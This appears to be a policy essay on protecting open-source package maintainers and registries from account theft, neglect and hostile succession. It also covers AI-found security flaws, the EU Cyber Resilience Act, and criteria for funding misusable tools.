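Two-factor login protects against stolen passwords by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. PyPI has required it of everyone who publishes there since January 2024, and npm began requiring it in 2022, starting with the maintainers of its most popular packages.

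A second factor would probably have stopped the theft of ctx, because the attacker could reset the maintainer's password but would not have had his phone. It did not stop the theft of chalk and debug in September 2025, because their maintainer followed a link in a fake email and typed both his password and his one-time code into a copy of the npm site. A hardware key would not have worked there, since it responds only to the real site's address. Neither one-time codes nor hardware keys help when the attacker controls a computer where the maintainer is already logged in, as happened with axios.

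Two-factor login takes a volunteer a few minutes to set up and perhaps the price of a security key, but some resent having to use it. In 2022 PyPI announced that it would require two-factor login for its most downloaded projects, which it labelled "critical", to prevent account theft. The developer of one of them, atomicwrites, deleted the package and uploaded it again to lose the label, which broke other people's software. He later regretted this and turned on two-factor login, but the requirement still led him to stop maintaining the package. He said that popular software was no longer worth his time for free.

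Registries can also do some of the work themselves. In June 2025 PyPI began checking whether the domains in its users' email addresses had expired, which required no work from maintainers. Within about two months it had stopped trusting more than 1,800 addresses.

Neither PyPI nor npm seems to have published the number of account thefts before and after it began requiring two-factor authentication, so the evidence is still limited to a handful of cases.

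### Publishing without permanent keys

Many projects publish through an automated build system, which used to need a permanent token that anyone could steal and use months later. PyPI has offered an alternative since 2023 and npm since 2025:

1. The package's owner tells the registry which repository, and which build script in it, may publish the package.
2. When the script runs, the host (GitHub, for example) issues a signed statement of which repository and script it is.
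3. The registry checks the statement and returns a token that, on PyPI, expires after 15 minutes.

If nobody has to store a password, a thief can't find an old one. Such a policy would have kept LiteLLM's attackers from getting the permanent passwords they used in March.

Publishing without permanent keys also makes the repository a target, as LiteLLM's October release showed. Owners also have to turn off the old way of publishing. Axios's maintainers were already publishing its main version without permanent keys in March, but a hijacked npm account could still publish directly.

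The change is a one-time task that takes perhaps half an hour for a volunteer whose code is already on GitHub. But it ties the project more closely to a few large companies, because the registries accept signed statements from only a short list of hosts.

In 2024 CISA pointed to security principles for package registries that it had published with open-source developers, and listed steps that npm, PyPI and three other registries were taking. It urged platforms that distribute AI models to work towards the same principles. These matter for models because anyone who steals a popular redistributor's account can replace files that thousands of people download.

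### A second person, or a day's wait

Requiring two people to approve each release protects against theft, sabotage and hostile successors. LiteLLM's October release had two approvals, both made with stolen tokens, so the second approval has to come from an identity that a thief can't access through the first.

Requiring a second person's approval makes sense for companies and large teams, but it could make one-person projects less safe. Half of the popular npm packages have nobody who could give that approval. If their maintainers had to find someone quickly, many would accept a helpful stranger, which is how Jia Tan got into xz.

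A waiting period gives some of the same protection without a second person. Some installers can ignore releases less than, say, a day old. Registries removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM (both times), telnyx and axios within four hours, so nobody who waited a day would have installed them from the registry. A day's wait would not have helped with xz, whose backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks.

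Waiting a day to install new releases requires no work from maintainers, but it also delays urgent fixes. Attackers could easily abuse an exception for security fixes by labeling a malicious release as one. Some warnings come from people whose computers have just misbehaved, and those would come later if everyone waited. But security companies scan new releases without waiting for victims, so a day is probably still long enough to catch most thefts.

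### Paying maintainers

Paying maintainers helps prevent neglect and, to some extent, hostile succession, since Collin was unpaid and short of time when Jia Tan appeared, but it doesn't prevent theft.

Germany's state-funded Sovereign Tech Agency has paid developers since 2022 to do agreed maintenance work on software that other software is built on, and had raised more than €24.6 million for this, according to the encyclopedia article *EU Sovereign Tech Fund*. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, pays for security work on widely used projects. In March 2026 seven AI and cloud businesses, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and its sister organisation, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

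These sums are small relative to the number of projects that might need them. About 6,500 npm packages have a single maintainer and more than a million downloads a month. If the funds divided $12.5 million equally among these packages, each would get about $1,900. The same money could pay about 80 developers $150,000 each for one year. Funders therefore have to choose which projects to support, and most one-person projects will never get a grant.

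OpenForum Europe's *Investing in Open Source Sustainability and Security* proposes a similar fund for the whole EU, which would pay for the long-term upkeep of existing software rather than new programs. In May 2026, supporters of the fund wrote to the President of the European Commission to ask for it (OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026)). Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is now piloting the idea. In its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November, the agency asked people to name one to three important technologies and explain why they mattered.

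The usual argument for a sovereign tech fund is the value of open-source software. In OpenForum Europe's *The Economic, Legal, and Political Feasibility of an EU Sovereign Tech Fund*, the economist Knut Blind attributes more than €100 billion of the EU's GDP to open source. That figure covers all open-source software together, so it does not show what another euro spent on maintenance would achieve.

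The best evidence that money helps comes from OpenSSL. After the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, a group of technology companies paid for two developers to work on it full-time, and it still has a team. But this is only one case, and few libraries are as important. For a better test, a funder could compare projects it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, checking three years later how many were still active and how quickly they fixed flaws. No funder seems to have published such a comparison.

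Volunteer maintainers who accept funding also have to handle applications, deadlines and invoices, and a contract makes it harder for them to stop. Some would rather have another maintainer than money.

### Successors and abandoned names

When a project's owner disappears, someone else needs the right to publish releases, and PyPI has a written policy for this. It treats a project as abandoned only if the owner can't be reached, has released nothing for 12 months and has shown no activity on the project's home page. PyPI's staff try to contact the owner at least three times over six weeks. Anyone who wants to take over the name must then show that they also tried to reach the owner, that they have improved the software in a fork, and that publishing the fork under another name wouldn't be enough.

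These conditions keep out opportunists, but a patient attacker could meet all of them. Jia Tan's useful contributions, for example, would have made a convincing fork. The conditions are also slow. After 12 months and six weeks, many users will have moved to a fork or will be running software with known flaws. A faster procedure would help honest and hostile successors equally. A registry could reduce the danger by making installers ask for confirmation before they accept the first release from a new owner, which would have warned event-stream's users.

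Projects are safer when maintainers choose a successor while they can still judge the candidates. Maintainers can add a second owner on PyPI or npm in minutes. GitHub also lets users name a successor, who can take over their public repositories seven days after submitting a death certificate or 21 days after submitting an obituary. The Linux distribution Debian keeps a public list of packages that need a new maintainer, and a team looks after them in the meantime.

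All of this takes a volunteer an hour at most, if they know someone they trust. If maintainers named someone early, successors would not have to struggle for access to the original repository, but they would still face a lack of time, which was their most common obstacle.

### Moving projects to foundations

A foundation can own the name, website, repository and bank account that would otherwise belong to one person or company. In November 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, received gVisor, a Google program that isolates untrusted software, including AI agents (Google's *This Week in Open Source for November 13, 2026* (2026)). The move limits what Google alone can do to gVisor. The project already had paid engineers, so neglect was probably never the main danger.

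Foundations can also impose release rules. At the Apache Software Foundation, at least three members of a project's committee must vote for a release. This is stricter than two-person approval, and it means a project with one maintainer can't publish releases there. Foundations therefore tend to suit projects that already have several maintainers. A volunteer who joins a foundation also gives up sole control and spends more time on votes and paperwork.

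### Watching heavily used one-person projects

Monitoring addresses neglect and gives early warning of the other failures. A registry or public agency would list the packages that many systems depend on but few people can publish, and check each one regularly.

Popularity is a poor guide to which projects need checking, since some well-known robustness tools are inactive. Owotogbe and colleagues argue that users of such tools should record the exact version, its maintenance status and the date they checked it. They suggest putting this in an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and software in an AI system. Someone who had tested a medical AI system with an abandoned tool could then see that the test was out of date.

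Spending one hour every three months on each of the 6,500 or so popular one-person npm packages would take 26,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time staff, which is affordable. They should watch for changes as well as low publisher counts, because xz looked safer after Jia Tan became its second publisher. A new publisher, a release that differs from the public code, or a group of unfamiliar accounts demanding a new maintainer would each be a reason to look more closely.

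Monitoring would not require volunteers to do anything, though a public label such as "at risk" might bring them more complaints. Public labels would also give attackers a list of targets. That is a reason to keep the notes private, but not to avoid monitoring, because attackers can already compile such a list from the registries' public data.

### The flood of flaws that AI finds

Because of AI, a maintainer who was keeping up in 2025 may be far behind now. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that OpenSSL's team went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In January, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying for reports of flaws because so many were worthless, but the problem since then has been the large number of genuine ones. Yang and colleagues found that half of the GitHub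 projects they sampled had adopted their rules on AI-generated work in or after November 2025, so many projects have had little time to adapt.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could use similar models. By May some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly, because they needed more time to write fixes (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). Its figures for 2 November show where the work piles up:

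| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by them as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this check | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers, of the 5,087 reported | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The reports went to 680 projects, averaging 7.5 each. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. A maintainer who fixed 7.5 such flaws one after another would need 15 weeks, longer than the 90 days after which finders usually publish the details. This estimate is rough because many of the flaws are less serious, some maintainers can work on several at once, and a few large projects probably received far more than the average. But it suggests that a volunteer could do nothing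 wrong and still not fix every flaw before its details are published.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of fixes strange and objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Anthropic's public record now gives details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends. For the others, it gives a coded fingerprint so that readers can later check that nobody altered the entries. This answers part of the objection, but outsiders still can't judge the roughly 31,600 candidates that no outside firm has checked.

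Volunteer maintainers have much less work to do when a report of a problem includes a tested fix. This is part of the idea behind Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June with about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. A shared team will receive reports, remove duplicates, help write fixes and send them to maintainers. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort".

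According to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, each Akrites member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee. Within two months of its launch, Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. Its reporting platform was due to open in September, so it is too early to know whether it will reduce maintainers' work.

Other help is mainly for paying customers. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to Lightwell, a project to repair open-source software for Red Hat's business clients. That is 400 times the March grant to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Lightwell's fixes help everyone else only if the original projects adopt them.

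### One repair centre or several?

The Eclipse Foundation, a Brussels-based organisation that hosts open-source projects, opposes sending flaw repairs through one body. Its *We All Depend on Open Source* does not name Akrites, but it describes the same plan, and its title is a reply to that of the Akrites open letter. The foundation accepts that somebody has to coordinate the work, but objects that one organisation, probably under US law, would hold a secret list of unfixed flaws in the world's software, and that its members would see the flaws before everyone else.

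The Eclipse Foundation gives two examples of one government's decision affecting defenders everywhere. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from using two AI models that were good at finding security flaws, and within hours the company switched them off for everyone. In 2025 the US-funded system that gives each known flaw its standard number nearly ran out of money. The Foundation wants a network of centres that cooperate under shared rules, a binding promise not to deny anyone access to AI security tools because of nationality, and neutral custody of secret reports of flaws. It doesn't want each continent to build a rival system, because attackers would benefit from the gaps.

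A "maintainer of last resort" would pose a danger similar to that of a single maintainer, but on a larger scale. It would need publishing rights to many abandoned packages, and anyone who stole those rights could reach every package's users.

Several centres are safer than one only if they divide the secrets. Suppose each centre has a 1% chance a year of leaking everything it holds. If five centres each keep the whole list, the chance that at least one leaks it rises from 1% to 4.9%. If each holds a fifth, the chance of some leak is still 4.9%, but almost any leak would expose only a fifth of the list. The expected loss is the same as with one centre, but a total loss becomes very unlikely. However, centres that don't see each other's reports can't remove duplicates, though they might be able to compare short descriptions or coded fingerprints without sharing the full details.

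The Eclipse Foundation competes with the Linux Foundation to host projects, so it has a stake in the answer. Its objection about jurisdiction is still sound, and Akrites could easily let organisations outside the US hold some of the reports.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

In 2024 the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold there. Early drafts alarmed open-source developers, who feared that volunteers would face the same duties as companies. The final text divides responsibility according to who earns money from the software.

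| | Volunteer | Open-source software steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is | A person who publishes or contributes to free software without earning money from it | An organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use | Anyone who sells or otherwise commercially supplies a product |
| Duties | None | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Secure design, fixes during a support period, reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
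| Since or from | – | 11 December 2027 | Reports since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Fines | None | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, and both dates still stand (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)).

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, only an organisation can be an open source steward (OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*). The foundations that host large projects are the obvious examples. Authorities can't fine a steward, but they can order it to correct its failings (OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*). A volunteer who runs a project alone usually falls outside the Act. The European Commission also exempts people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for.

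Manufacturers must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a full notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix being available, or within a month for a severe incident (European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*). According to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a severe incident can include malicious code running on users' computers, so a company that sells a product in the EU might have to report a release like LiteLLM's in October. The authorities don't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

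The duty can affect volunteers indirectly. A manufacturer that traces an exploited flaw to an open-source component may write to the component's maintainer for help. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) says the responsibility stays with the manufacturer. The maintainer can ignore the email, though a worried volunteer who receives 20 such emails may not feel free to do so.

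The rules that start in December 2027 could help maintainers more. Manufacturers that find a flaw in a component must then tell whoever maintains it and share any fix they have written. They must also deal with flaws in their products for a support period, normally at least five years, even if the people who wrote the components have left. That gives a company a reason to find out whether an important library has one tired maintainer, and perhaps to pay for another.

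Fermigier notes that the EU has not yet published the technical standards that manufacturers are supposed to follow, and that manufacturers have to type reports by hand into about 20 fields. The English and French texts also differ on whether a company can be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another. Under the July guidance, which isn't binding, a company can be both, even for two editions of the same program. The boundary between a volunteer and a manufacturer matters most for maintainers who start to earn money. Donations that cover a project's costs don't make it commercial, but selling support at a profit can, so a scheme to help maintainers sell their services could give them a manufacturer's duties.

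The Act addresses security flaws that attackers can exploit, not misuse by users, so a nudification program with no such flaws could meet its technical requirements.

### When support also helps misuse

Funding a maintainer, assigning an engineer to fix flaws or choosing a good successor would each prolong the life of a misusable tool as well as a useful one. Withholding help is also risky, because if a government or campaign drives out the maintainer of a face-swapping program, its users may have to choose among forks run by strangers.

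The stakes on each side depend largely on how long a replacement takes. Suppose a tool has 100,000 users who all need its updates, and 20,000 of them misuse it. The maintainer quits under pressure, and half of the users install the most popular fork, which has a 2% chance of being malicious.

| | Fork ready in 7 days | Fork ready in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse prevented, as misusers stopped for a year | about 380 | about 9,900 |
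| Cost to others, as legitimate users without the tool for a year | about 1,500 | about 39,500 |
| Expected number of infected users | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented. With a short delay, the first two rows are both small, so the risk of a hostile fork matters more. A long delay raises both, and the decision depends on how bad the misuse is compared with what legitimate users lose. A fake nude photograph of a woman harms her much more than a month without updates harms a hobbyist, so simply counting the people affected would give the wrong answer for some tools.

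Much of the conflict disappears if policies separate security measures for everyone from support that somebody has to grant. PyPI should apply the same login rules to a face-swapping program as to a calculator, because an attack on the program's users would not protect the people in the images, and a stolen account could spread malware far beyond those users' computers. Registries should also warn about hostile releases of any package. Money, engineers, a place in a foundation and help finding a successor are scarce, so funders have to choose who gets them anyway.

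Three criteria can guide that choice:

- **Main purpose.** What the maintainer built and advertises the tool for, judged by its default settings, its examples and the places where it sends users for help. A single sentence about "research use" should count for little.
- **Breadth of legitimate use.** How many different kinds of honest work people do with it, and whether they have a good alternative.
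- **Number of dependent systems.** How many other programs and organisations would break or become unsafe if it failed. A thousand nudification websites that share a component should not count in its favour.

| Software | Main purpose | Legitimate use | Dependent systems | Support that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression library, such as xz | General | Very broad | Very many | All of it, including money and a second maintainer |
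| Program that runs AI models, such as llama.cpp | General | Broad | Many | All of it, although people also run uncensored models on it |
| Face-swapping program | Film and entertainment, with frequent abuse | Moderate | Few | Money for security and safeguards only |
| Tool that removes models' refusals, such as Heretic | Removing safeguards | Narrower, including security testing | Few | No grants, but protection of its name |
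| Nudification program | Abuse | None worth protecting | None that count | None |

Where to place each row is a judgement, and people will disagree most about the middle two. The number of dependent systems should usually decide the placement of general-purpose software, because its failure harms people who never chose to use it. Main purpose should decide the placement of the last row, which is a matter for criminal law.

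When the maintainer of Heretic or a similar tool stops, the registry can block new uploads under the old name and refuse to transfer it. This prevents an impostor from sending an update to existing users, without spending public money on prolonging the tool. Users can still install a hostile fork, but they have to choose it themselves. Maintainers could ask the registry for this protection before they leave, and anyone who presses a maintainer to quit should help arrange it.

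Funders that avoid judging what tools are for will still favour some tools over others. The German agency's survey covers components that other software is built on and leaves out products limited to a single vendor or customer market. This test would tend to exclude most face-swapping programs without anyone deciding whether they are harmful. It would include llama.cpp, which is reasonable by the criteria above, but it might leave out a tool for detecting sexual deepfakes if few other programs depend on it.
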